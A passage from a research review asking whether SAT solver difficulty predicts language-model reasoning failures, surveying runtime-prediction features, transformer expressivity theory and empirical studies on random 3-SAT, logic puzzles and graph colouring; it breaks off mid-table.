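SATzilla also used a classifier that predicts from the features whether a formula is satisfiable. It was right for 94% of random formulas, 92% of industrial ones and 70% of handmade ones. The features therefore contain much information about satisfiability as well as difficulty. If a language model uses similar cues, a predictor of when it answers correctly may be detecting which formulas' satisfiability is easy to guess.

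Smith-Miles and colleagues developed a related approach, now called instance space analysis. It uses features to place instances on a two-dimensional map, with similar instances close together, and marks where each algorithm does well. Such a map can show that two solvers fail in different regions, or that a benchmark covers only a small part of the space of possible instances.

### A model built on community structure

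SATzilla uses a mixed collection of features, and many of them work for reasons that are hard to explain. Li and colleagues wanted features that might also explain why solvers are fast on industrial formulas. They took the graph that connects variables appearing in the same clause and divided it into communities, which are groups of variables with many connections to each other and few to the rest. They then divided each community in the same way until further division no longer helped. Most of their 49 features describe the resulting hierarchy, such as the size of the smallest communities and the number of connections between communities. The few others are standard measures such as density.

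With these features, a random forest predicted the log runtime of the solver MapleSAT with an R² of 0.83. R² compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average log runtime. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on the constant guess. Five of the features alone gave 0.77.

The data for this model came from 1,880 formulas, split equally among five categories. Li and colleagues had removed the formulas that MapleSAT solved in zero seconds and those it could not solve in 5,000 seconds, so the score of 0.83 does not cover the hardest formulas. They describe the score as the share of variation the model explains in its training set, which is a weaker test than predicting runtimes for formulas the model has never seen.

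A model could also get a good pooled score just by recognising a formula's category and predicting that category's average runtime, because the same features identified the category with about 99% accuracy. Separate models for each category avoid this problem, and their scores varied widely.

| Category | R² |
|---|---|
| Agile | 0.94 |
| Crafted | 0.85 |
| Random | 0.81 |
| Verification | 0.74 |
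| Cryptography | 0.48 |

Over half the variation among cryptographic formulas remained unexplained, and Li and colleagues could not say what makes them hard.

They also generated formulas to test the effect of individual features. Raising the size of the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20 increased the solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000. Adding a fifth level to the hierarchy increased it from 0.03 seconds to more than 5,000. But both changes also made the formulas larger, because the total number of variables in these formulas is the size of the smallest communities times their number. Some of the extra time may be due to size alone.

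### When the same instance takes a second or a week

Many solvers make random choices, so their running time can vary enormously between runs on the same instance. Suppose a solver finishes in one second with probability 0.99 and otherwise takes a million seconds. Its average running time is about 10,000 seconds, but someone who ran it ten times would have about a 90% chance of seeing only one-second runs and estimating the average at one second.

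Runtime distributions with this character are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of a very long run shrinks much more slowly than exponentially. The slightly narrower term "long-tailed" applies when, for any fixed extra time s,

Pr(T > t + s | T > t) → 1 as t grows,

where T is the running time. In words, the longer a run has already lasted, the more certain it is to last another hour. The remedy is to give up and start again with new random choices. In the example, restarting after every unsuccessful second reduces the expected time from 10,000 seconds to about 1.01. Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, proved that restarts help for all long-tailed distributions.

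Lorenz and Wörz also show how much difficulty can depend on how a problem is written. They took satisfiable formulas and made 5,000 versions of each by adding random clauses that already followed from the original, which left the solutions unchanged. They then ran local-search solvers, which start from a complete assignment and change one variable at a time, 100 times on each version. The average effort varied between versions, and its distribution appeared to be long-tailed. A language model could likewise be sensitive to wording or clause order, and features that describe only a formula's logical content would miss this.

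Instance features cannot explain why runs on the same instance differ, because the features do not change. Observing the start of a run can help predict its length. In *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised solver 5,000 times on one puzzle, which required completing a 34-by-34 grid so that no symbol repeated in any row or column. They recorded the solver's behaviour over its first 1,000 choices, including how deep the search went and how evenly the empty cells were spread. From these records, their model predicted with 96.3% accuracy whether a run would take longer than the median, compared with 48.9% for a baseline that ignored them.

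The advantage shrank when every run used a different grid, although all the grids had the same size and number of empty cells. Accuracy was 71.5%, against a baseline of 53.9%. The advantage was also smaller for a general SAT solver on another single grid, where Horvitz and colleagues reached 60.3%, against a baseline of 51.7%. They attribute the difference between solvers to the first solver's records, which included details specific to these puzzles.

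### New instances and new distributions

Most of the accuracy figures above were measured on new instances of the same kind the models were trained on. Hutter and colleagues divided each set at random, so every test instance came from the same source as the training instances. Even on such instances, a random division can overstate accuracy, because competition formulas often come in series of 5 to 40 similar instances, and members of the same series end up on both sides. Xu and colleagues kept repeated copies of formulas that recurred in several competitions and then divided their data at random, so the same formula could appear in both training and testing.

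The 2007 competition was a stricter test for SATzilla because its models were trained only on formulas from earlier years. Xu and colleagues later re-ran the industrial category with a version trained on earlier industrial formulas. This version solved 87% of the formulas, while Picosat, the best of the four medal winners by this measure, solved 82%. Under the competition's own scoring system, however, the SATzilla version came third. The result is evidence that the method works on a new year's formulas, but those formulas came from the same competition series. The test also measured how well SATzilla chose solvers, which is easier than predicting their running times.

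The methods themselves make it harder to predict beyond the training distribution. A random forest averages running times from its training data, so it can never predict a run longer than the longest one there. Ridge regression can, but on the varied collection of integer programs, one version made a few predictions so extreme that its RMSE in log running time was about 270 million. Li and colleagues also warn that conclusions drawn from one solver and one choice of benchmarks may not generalise.

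### The standard for predicting language-model failures

Researchers can train the same kind of statistical model to predict a language model's probability of answering correctly rather than a solver's running time. Later studies have done this, and the experience with solvers suggests three tests for these predictors.

The predictor should be tested on instances that were not in its training data. Reworded copies of an instance should stay on the same side of the train-test split, as should instances from the same series. Each instance also needs several responses from the language model, just as a randomised solver needs several runs.

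The predictor should also beat a baseline that uses only the size of the instance. For a language model, size means the number of variables, the number of clauses and the length of the prompt, since a longer prompt may cause errors regardless of its content. If the predictor is scored by plain accuracy, it should also be compared with one that always predicts the more common outcome.

Finally, a predictor fitted to one distribution should be tested on another, for example by training it on random 3-SAT and testing it on scheduling or graph colouring. If it fails on the new problems, its features may reflect the peculiarities of one generator more than anything that makes problems hard for the language model. It can still help someone decide which problems from the original distribution to send to a stronger system.

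## Theory of transformers: what step-by-step computation implies for hard instances

Which formulas are hard for a solver depends on its method, so it makes sense to ask what methods a language model could use. Almost all language models are transformers, networks that pass every token of a text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, all positions simultaneously gather information from earlier positions through an operation called attention. The number of layers does not grow with the input, so a formula with ten thousand clauses goes through as many layers as a formula with ten.

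### Answering without written steps

Suppose a formula sets A to true, contains the clauses (not A or B), (not B or C), (not C or D) and so on for a thousand variables, and requires the last variable to be false. It is unsatisfiable, but removing any one clause would make it satisfiable. Unit propagation has to set B before C, and C before D. If a transformer must answer in the next token, it has to fit all these dependent deductions into its layers.

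Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved such a limit for transformers whose internal numbers have only about log n bits for an input of n tokens. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute anything that such a transformer computes in one pass. A threshold circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that check whether enough of their inputs are true. Fixed depth means that the longest path from input to output stays the same length as the input grows, though the circuit may contain very many gates. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

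Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If so, no transformer that answers at once can decide every Horn formula correctly. The same holds for SAT if TC⁰ is smaller than NP. The first assumption was still unproved when Kolaitis and Sengupta surveyed the field in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at memory. A program can reproduce a transformer's single pass with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, because it can recompute any intermediate value when it needs it. Let L be the class of problems solvable with that much memory, and NL the class solvable when the machine may also guess. No transformer can decide all large 2-SAT formulas (those with two literals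 per clause) in one pass unless L = NL. The same holds for Horn formulas unless L = P, which would be even more surprising.

These limits do not match solver hardness. 2-SAT and Horn formulas are easy for solvers, while parity formulas on expanders are hard. Yet once the charges of a connected graph are known, a threshold circuit can decide its parity formula by checking whether their sum is odd.

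Both results concern exact answers on sufficiently large inputs, and neither gives the input size at which failures begin. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that a transformer may easily solve the same problems on small inputs. Their proof also does not cover a model that reads its own output before answering.

### What written steps add

Each token that a reasoning model writes becomes part of its input, so the layers run again and can use the earlier results. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. The transformer essentially writes the value of one gate at each step, and later steps read the values they need. The longest possible chain of dependent operations therefore grows from the number of layers to T.

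They also trained transformers on tasks such as composing a series of permutations. Models that wrote out their steps needed only a few layers to learn these tasks, while models that didn't needed many layers or failed.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much a transformer gains from step-by-step computation on an input of n tokens, and shows that the gain depends on how much the transformer may write.

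| Written steps | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | only problems in L, so neither 2-SAT nor Horn-SAT if L is smaller than NL |
| proportional to n | everything a finite-state machine can decide, and perhaps more |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P, including 2-SAT and Horn-SAT |

The positive results in the last two rows assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the layers normalise their values. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and writes one step for each step the machine takes. The text records the machine's past steps but not the tape itself, so the transformer has to work out which symbol is now under the machine's head. It adds up the head's moves to get its position, finds the last time the head was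 there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

Hazra and colleagues found that R1 was almost always right on 2-SAT and Horn formulas, which fits the last row. For SAT in general, polynomially many steps are enough only if P = NP. If P and NP differ, as most researchers expect, any transformer that gets every formula right must write chains whose length grows faster than any polynomial on the worst formulas. This result doesn't identify those formulas or show how long the chain must be for any particular formula.

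Turing machines are also a poor guide to running time in practice. They have to move along the tape to reach a stored value, so a program that takes t operations on an ordinary computer can take about t² on a Turing machine. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) proved that three variants of the transformer can avoid most of this slowdown, running programs built from simple instructions in about t · log²(n + t) written steps. One variant has layers that widen slowly as the input grows, one reasons in vectors instead of words, and one has an added recurrent layer. In principle, such a model could run a modern SAT solver in its own reasoning without taking many more steps than the solver does.

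### A transformer that decides 3-SAT by backtracking

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) constructs a transformer that solves 3-SAT using DPLL, a Davis-Putnam backtracking search, and writes each trial value, forced value and backtrack as a token. For any maximum of p variables and c clauses, the paper gives weights for a seven-layer transformer that decides every 3-SAT formula within those limits in at most p · 2^(p+1) steps.

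The construction works because attention is well suited to unit propagation. Attention compares two lists of numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The transformer represents a clause as a list with a 1 for each literal the clause contains and a 0 for every other literal. A second list has a 1 for each literal that the current assignment has not made false and a 0 for the rest. The sum of the products is the number of literals that could still make the clause true.

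The five-clause formula from the opening section shows how this works, although its clauses have only two literals. Let the entries stand for A, B, C, not A, not B and not C, in that order. After the trial choice A = true, the clause (not A or C) gives

(0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) · (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1) = 1.

Only one literal is left, so C must be true. With C = true added, the clause (not A or not C) gives

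(0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) · (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0) = 0.

When a clause has no literal left that could make it true, there is a conflict, so the transformer writes a backtrack token. It compares the assignment with all clauses at once, so the limit on steps does not depend on the number of clauses, c.

At 20 variables the limit is about 42 million steps, but the actual chains were far shorter. Pan and colleagues ran the transformer on random formulas with 4 to 20 variables and densities between 4.1 and 4.4. Every verdict was correct, and no chain exceeded 8p · 2^(0.08p) tokens, where p is the number of variables. That is about 485 tokens at 20 variables. Many of the formulas came in pairs that differed in a single literal, one satisfiable and one not, so counting clauses or literals could not have revealed the answers.

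For this transformer, solver hardness does predict chain length, at least if the solver also uses DPLL.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Pan and colleagues programmed their weights instead of learning them through training. Even those weights work only for formulas up to a fixed size, because attention blends information from many positions and the resulting errors matter more as formulas grow.

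To test what transformers can learn in training, they trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on sets of 500,000 formulas with worked DPLL traces. One group of models trained on formulas of 6 to 10 variables and another on formulas of 11 to 15. On new formulas of the sizes they had trained on, the models gave the right verdict at least 99% of the time, even when a different method had generated the formulas. Their accuracy fell drastically on larger formulas. These models learned to reproduce complete solver traces, whereas R1 learned mostly from whether its final answers were right, so the same limit may not apply to R1. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is to connect results about capacity with the behaviour of trained models.

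### How many tokens a task needs

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) study how much a model has to write as its input grows. They use a simplified picture of a transformer called a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), which limits how much information can reach the next token. The text can be split at any point into a prefix and a suffix. The next token can depend on the whole suffix, but it gets only two things from the prefix: a summary of *a* bits, computed without seeing the suffix, and up to *b* individual tokens, which can be chosen based on the suffix. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for every input length and every split, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

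Deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s is BAPO-easy, because one bit of information about the prefix is enough. Majority, the task of deciding whether the 1s outnumber the 0s, is BAPO-hard, because the answer may depend on the exact number of 1s in the prefix. In a prefix of 100 digits, that number can be anything from 0 to 100, which takes seven bits to record, and longer prefixes need more.

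Two other BAPO-hard tasks are triplet matching and reachability. In triplet matching, the model must determine whether any two numbers in a list can be added to the last number to give a multiple of some fixed number. In reachability, it must determine whether a path of one-way connections leads from one point in a network to another.

A model can solve BAPO-hard tasks by writing intermediate tokens, each produced within the same limits. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that the number of tokens must then grow at least in proportion to the input length for majority and triplet matching, and to the number of connections for reachability. If a chain is too short, they can construct two inputs with opposite answers that give the model identical information at every step, so it writes the same chain for both and gets one wrong. But some BAPO-hard tasks can be solved with a short chain. For example,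 following k pointers through a list takes only k tokens, however long the list is.

They prove no such bound for SAT, but reachability generalizes the implication chain from the start of this section. To encode it as a formula, each connection from i to j becomes the clause (not i or j), the starting point is set to true, and the destination is set to false. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when a path exists. A solver settles it by unit propagation with at most one conflict, however many connections the network has. The formula just restates the list of connections, so a model with BAPO's limits should still need a long chain of thought. Conflict counts would not reflect this difficulty, although the solver's running time also grows with the number of clauses.

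Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the three hard tasks, with 500 instances at each of six sizes from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 soon did no better than guessing as inputs grew. With any level of reasoning, it was almost always right, and its reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching at the largest size, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%.

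Proportional growth supports the theory only weakly, because any method that goes through the input item by item would produce it. Limiting chain length is a better test. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in a fixed number of words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words restored only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words produced nearly perfect scores at the largest size. On majority, the model often refused to count digit by digit or jumped to a wrong total, so a model may fail to carry out a simple method even when told to use it.

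### Errors that build up

The capacity results assume that the transformer carries out every step correctly. Trained models make mistakes. As an illustration, suppose each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the answer. The chance that T steps all succeed is then

(1 − e)^T.

With an invented error rate of e = 0.001, this is about 0.90 at 100 steps, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.007 at 5,000.

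*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen et al., 2026) applies the same formula to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. At the same error rate of one mistake in a thousand moves, the chance of success would be 0.88 with seven disks, 0.36 with ten and 0.02 with twelve. The formula therefore gives a steep fall in accuracy even for a model that follows the right algorithm. This conflicts with the paper's hypothesis that accuracy should decline gradually if a model follows an algorithm and abruptly if it relies on pattern matching, and it makes an accuracy collapse poor evidence of pattern matching.

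The assumption that errors are independent and always fatal is doubtful, since models can check and repair their work. If a model repaired nine mistakes out of ten, the effective error rate would drop to 0.0001, and 5,000 steps would succeed with probability 0.61, ignoring the extra steps spent on checking. Repair is easier when the answer is a proposed solution, which a model can test quickly, than when it is a verdict of unsatisfiable, which it can't.

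The formula can be far off, as the models that Pan and colleagues trained show. In one test on formulas of 11 to 15 variables, 14% of the traces failed a strict check of every step, but only 0.2% of the verdicts were wrong. Chance alone would have produced the right verdict for only about half of the faulty traces, yet nearly all of them ended in it, so most of the mistakes must have been harmless or repaired.

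Errors can also cluster. One wrong value may invalidate every later deduction that uses it, and a model may become less reliable as its output gets longer. The illustrative formula doesn't account for either effect.

### Three rival predictions

If a reasoning model searches as a solver does, it should fail most often on the formulas that take the solver the most work. If errors build up with each step, failures should depend on how many steps the model's own method takes, and that method may differ from the solver's. A model that mainly reuses patterns from its training should fail on unfamiliar formulas, whatever their logical difficulty. Peng and colleagues support this last possibility with experiments by McCoy and colleagues, in which language models did worse on improbable inputs and on tasks with improbable answers.

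These accounts make different predictions about some pairs of formulas.

| Comparison | Solver-like search | Accumulated errors | Reused patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity formulas of similar size on an expander and a ladder | more failures on the expander | more failures on whichever takes the model more steps | no difference if both are equally familiar |
| A long and a short chain of implications | little difference, since each causes at most one conflict | more failures on the long chain | little difference if both look ordinary |
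| A pigeonhole formula before and after renaming its variables and shuffling its clauses | little difference | little difference | more failures after the change |

Verma made the change in the last row, and accuracy dropped sharply for one model but not for another, so the answer may differ between models.

Solver hardness and chain length can also predict the same failures. If a model searches like a solver and makes occasional mistakes, harder formulas lead to longer chains, which contain more mistakes. The predictions differ when the model has a shorter method than the solver. On Verma's expander formulas with about 60 variables, a budget of 25,000 tokens would leave a model fewer than five tokens for each of Glucose's 5,550 conflicts, too few to write out that search. But adding up the 40 or so parity equations would fit well within the budget.

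## Studies that vary difficulty and record accuracy

Researchers have plotted models' accuracy against the difficulty of formulas, logic puzzles and graphs, and in every study accuracy fell as difficulty rose. What we can infer about solver hardness from this depends on how the researchers measured difficulty and what else changed with it.

### Random formulas on both sides of the transition

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*. They generated 60,000 random 3-SAT formulas with up to ten variables and densities from 1 to 11, and sampled about 6,000 for their experiments. Some prompts gave the formula as lists of numbers, with −4 standing for "not variable 4". Others presented it as a menu puzzle in which each variable is a dish and each clause is a diner. A diner is content if the order includes a dish they like or leaves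 out a dish they dislike. The three-clause formula from the opening section, (A or B), (not A or C), (not B or not C), becomes three diners. The first likes pie and burgers, the second dislikes pie and likes nachos, and the third dislikes both burgers and nachos. Ordering pie and nachos but no burgers satisfies them all.

Hazra and colleagues asked six language models to solve 3-SAT problems or report that no solution exists. GPT-4 Turbo did well at low clause densities, but its accuracy fell to about 10% near the phase transition before recovering at high densities. Only GPT-4 Turbo showed this easy-hard-easy pattern, which solvers also show. The five other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, did not recover at high densities. Hazra and colleagues concluded that language models could not do the reasoning that 3-SAT requires.

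In 2025 Hazra and colleagues softened that conclusion after testing newer models on about 5,000 formulas. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 again dropped to about 10% accuracy near the transition, but this time all four recovered at high densities. R1's accuracy also fell near the transition but remained far higher than the others'. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, and Hazra and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning explains the gap between the two. But R1 could write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, while V3 had a limit of 8,000, so the higher limit may explain some of the gap.

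A score of 10% is well below what a model would get by always giving the empty answer, because many formulas near the transition are unsatisfiable and the task accepts an empty answer for those. Most of the models must therefore have been proposing assignments that didn't work. On the yes/no version of the task, every model except R1 had trouble recognising unsatisfiable formulas.

Hazra and colleagues also compared accuracy with the satisfiability ratio, which is the share of all assignments that satisfy the formula:

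satisfiability ratio = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2^n.

For the three-clause formula above, this ratio is 2/8, or 0.25. Among satisfiable formulas, most models did better when the ratio was higher, near the transition and away from it, as one would expect if they try only a few assignments. R1's accuracy was about the same at every ratio. Hazra and colleagues compare this to a classical solver, which is correct however few solutions there are. The comparison holds for accuracy but not for effort, since a solver usually finishes sooner when there are many solutions. If R1's mistakes tracked solver effort closely, they should have become rarer as the ratio rose.

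### Formulas that have a transition but are easy

The same experiments included 2-SAT and a version of Horn-SAT with clauses of one or three literals. The models other than R1 did worse on 2-SAT near its transition at a density of 1 but showed no clear pattern on Horn formulas. R1 was almost always right on both, and its accuracy did not dip at the 2-SAT transition.

The 2-SAT dip is hard to explain if solver hardness causes the errors, because 2-SAT is easy at every density and a solver has no comparable peak of effort there. Something else about the transition must have lowered accuracy, such as the shrinking number of solutions. The evidence for the dip is also incomplete, because no densities below the transition point of 1 were tested.

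R1's near-perfect scores also need careful interpretation, because only about 16% of the 2-SAT and Horn formulas that Hazra and colleagues generated were satisfiable. A model that always answered "no solution" would be right on about 84% of them. In the 3-SAT pool of 2024, two thirds of the formulas were satisfiable, so a model had to produce a working assignment much more often.

### Logic puzzles and solver conflicts

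Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, measured solver effort on each puzzle. Their puzzles describe N houses in a row and M attributes, such as the occupant's name, drink and hobby. Each attribute has N values, one for each house, and clues such as "the person who likes milk is Eric" narrow down which value goes where. The values of one attribute can be arranged in N! ways, so the number of possible grids is

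(N!)^M.

A puzzle with three houses and three attributes has 6³ = 216 possible grids. Four houses with five attributes give 24⁵, or about 8 million, and six houses with six attributes give about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

Lin and colleagues made each puzzle by filling in a grid at random, listing clues that were true of it, and removing clues as long as a solver confirmed that only one solution remained. Every puzzle therefore has exactly one solution, so unlike with random formulas, the number of solutions doesn't vary and a model can't score by guessing that no solution exists. The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes.

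For each puzzle they ran Z3, a general-purpose solver, 32 times and averaged the number of conflicts. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by making one deduction after another.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles that six models solved, grouped by the number of possible grids. A puzzle counted as solved only if every cell was right.

| Model | All | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
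|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 71.4 | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The figure for o1 is the best of three runs, while the other models had one run each, so o1's narrow lead over R1 means little. Lin and colleagues report that most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about 10⁷ possible grids or needed more than about 20 conflicts. These thresholds describe the models of early 2025 and may not hold for later ones. They also vary a great deal between the models in the table, since o1 solved 78% of the puzzles in a group where GPT-4o solved 2.5%.

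Larger grids also require longer answers. A puzzle with two houses and two attributes has four cells to fill, and one with six of each has 36. If a model got each cell right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it would solve about 81% of the smallest puzzles and 16% of the largest. Accuracy could therefore fall as puzzles grow, even if the larger ones were no harder per cell.

### Do some puzzles defeat a model every time?

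Lin and colleagues also drew 128 answers from GPT-4o for each puzzle. Counting a puzzle as solved if at least one answer was right raised the share solved from 31.7% to 69.1%. In practice, someone would need to know which answer to pick, and taking the most common values reached only about 38%. But the result helps with the opening section's question of whether a low average score means the same low chance of success on every instance or success on some and failure on others.

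Take the group with 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ possible grids, where GPT-4o solved 2.5% of puzzles with a single answer. If each puzzle in the group had the same 2.5% chance, the share with at least one success in 128 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.025)^128 ≈ 0.96.

The actual share was 49%, so GPT-4o's chances must have differed greatly between puzzles, with almost no chance on about half of them. The calculation is rough, because the single answer used the model's most likely wording at each step, while the 128 answers were sampled randomly. The group also mixes five grid sizes, so the puzzles GPT-4o almost never solves may be the larger ones. Comparing conflict counts within a single grid size would show whether solver effort predicts which puzzles these are, but Lin and colleagues report accuracy against conflicts for all sizes together.

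### Reasoning tokens per conflict

OpenAI hides its models' reasoning but reports how many tokens it took. Lin and colleagues found that o1-preview used roughly 400 hidden tokens per Z3 conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts. Above 30 conflicts, the number of tokens levelled off, and they suggest that o1-preview had reached the limit of its capacity to reason. The model tended to use more tokens on puzzles it got wrong than on those it got right.

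The data don't establish that the model goes through the same dead ends as the solver and spends about 400 tokens on each, though a steady ratio might suggest it. Hidden tokens also rose with the number of possible grids, and a model that never backtracked would still write more on larger grids because they have more clues to read and more cells to fill in.

### Graph colouring with the number of vertices fixed

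Size plays a smaller part in *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025). Heyman and Zylberberg asked models to colour the vertices of a small graph so that no two connected vertices match, or to say that this is impossible. They used five problem sets, ranging from four vertices with two colours to eight vertices with four colours. Within each set, only the edges varied.

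Heyman and Zylberberg measured difficulty with a deliberately simple graph-colouring program. It starts at a random vertex and gives it the first colour that none of its neighbours has. It then moves to a random uncoloured neighbour and does the same, or jumps elsewhere if there is none. If a vertex already has neighbours of every colour, the run fails. They ran the program 10,000 times on each graph and called the share of successful runs the greedy score. On a graph with a score of 0.3, the program, which never revises a choice, failed in 70% of its runs. The score measures how often one pass is enough to colour the graph, not how long a full solver takes.

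The table gives approximate error rates for the two reasoning models on colourable eight-vertex graphs, with the problem stated in mathematical terms.

| Model | Greedy score from 0.5 to 0.9 | Greedy score below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 4.5% | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3% | 10.5% |

Both models made about three and a half times as many errors on the graphs with lower scores. Heyman and Zylberberg take this as a sign that reasoning models had improved more at working step by step than at exploring alternatives. By contrast, errors by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two other standard models rose most between graphs that the greedy program almost always solved and those in the middle range, and much less below that range. All four were wrong more than 60% of the time on the eight-vertex graphs with scores below 0.9. Heyman and Zylberberg call this pattern puzzling, because a model that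 worked greedily and otherwise accurately should keep getting worse as the score falls. They infer that graphs with lower scores are also harder in some other way.

The number of edges could partly explain the errors. More edges make the prompt longer, leave fewer valid colourings and tend to lower the greedy score. But edges can't be the full explanation, because both reasoning models made few errors on uncolourable graphs, which generally have the most edges. Many of those graphs contain a group of vertices that are all connected to each other and outnumber the colours, which is easy to spot. R1 made almost no errors on uncolourable graphs except on some of the seven-vertex ones without such a group.

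Both o1-mini and R1 generally made more errors when a graph was described as a group of friends who refuse to wear the same colour of shirt than when the same graph was described mathematically. Neither model was perfect even on four-vertex graphs, where colouring is trivial. R1 got 2 of 315 answers wrong in the mathematical version and 1 of 315 in the version with friends.

### SAT at a constant density

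Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SATQuest*, instead fixed the clause density at four clauses per variable and tested models on formulas with 3 to 16 variables. The formulas come in pairs with nearly the same structure, one satisfiable and one not, and a model gets credit for its verdicts only if both are right. A model that always gives the same verdict would score zero, and one that flips a coin would score 25%.

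Zhao and colleagues measured solver effort by counting decisions, the trial choices that the solver makes. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of decisions rose, gradually for o3-mini and R1 and steeply for weaker models. Density can't explain the drop, because it was constant. But the formulas ranged from 3 variables and 12 clauses to 16 variables and 64 clauses, so those that took more decisions were usually larger.

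Besides deciding whether formulas were satisfiable and finding satisfying assignments, models had to do three harder tasks on unsatisfiable formulas. One was to find a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is an unsatisfiable set of clauses that becomes satisfiable if any clause is removed. In the five-clause formula from the opening section, all five clauses are needed. When the formulas were in mathematical notation, o3-mini found a satisfying assignment for 86% of the satisfiable ones but a minimal unsatisfiable subset for only 14% of the unsatisfiable ones. Zhao and colleagues say that this ordering of tasks matches the ordering by number of solver decisions. The match is hard to interpret because they used a different solver for each of the three harder tasks, and a decision in one solver may not represent the same amount of work as a decision in another.

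The study's most useful comparison holds solver effort constant. Zhao and colleagues wrote every formula in four ways, including ordinary mathematical notation and a story about children who like certain cookies. All four versions express the same formula, so a solver needs the same number of decisions for each. The table shows how often two models found a satisfying assignment.

| Model | Mathematical notation | Solver input format | Story |
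|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86% | 87% | 90% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76% | 67% | 57% |

R1 failed on 24% of the formulas in mathematical notation and 43% of the same formulas written as a story. No measure computed from the formula alone can explain the difference. Since o3-mini showed no such loss, sensitivity to wording seems to depend on the model. Zhao and colleagues used a single story template, so other stories might have affected R1 more or less.

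### Nine puzzles and a second meaning of "phase transition"

The nine-puzzle study by Utsho and colleagues, from April 2026, covers newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The puzzles include SAT, graph colouring, Sudoku, the Tower of Hanoi and Rubik's Cube, and a program checks every answer against the rules. Accuracy was high at low difficulty settings but fell quickly, often by more than 50%, past a point that varied between tasks. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and doing better on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

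Utsho and colleagues call this behaviour "phase-transition-like", and a January 2026 study of "logical phase transitions" in language models also uses the term for an accuracy collapse. Such a collapse differs from the phase transition in random 3-SAT, which is a property of the formulas themselves. An accuracy collapse depends on the model, so with a better model it can happen at a different difficulty or not happen at all. Accuracy could also collapse on puzzles that have no phase transition.

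In the Tower of Hanoi, a short rule gives every move, so a program that knows the rule never has to search or backtrack, and the number of moves alone is enough to explain a collapse in accuracy. For SAT, the difficulty setting is the number of variables and clauses, with no measure of solver effort. GPT-5 Pro and the other models had to return a complete satisfying assignment, and the checking program cannot accept "unsatisfiable" as a correct answer. Any unsatisfiable formula in the test would therefore count as a failure for every model.

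The definition of the collapse point raises another difficulty. Utsho and colleagues place it where accuracy falls fastest:

λ* = the value of λ at which |d Acc(λ) / dλ| is largest,

where λ is the difficulty setting and Acc(λ) is the accuracy at that setting. Nearly every falling curve has a steepest point, including one that declines gently, so finding λ* doesn't show that a collapse took place. Its position also depends on how far apart the tested settings are. And where difficulty has several components, as it does for SAT, the steepest point depends on which component the researcher raises and by how much.

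### What else changes along the curve

The studies measured solver effort differently, and none held every aspect of size fixed.

| Study | Measure of solver effort | Was size fixed? |
|---|---|---|
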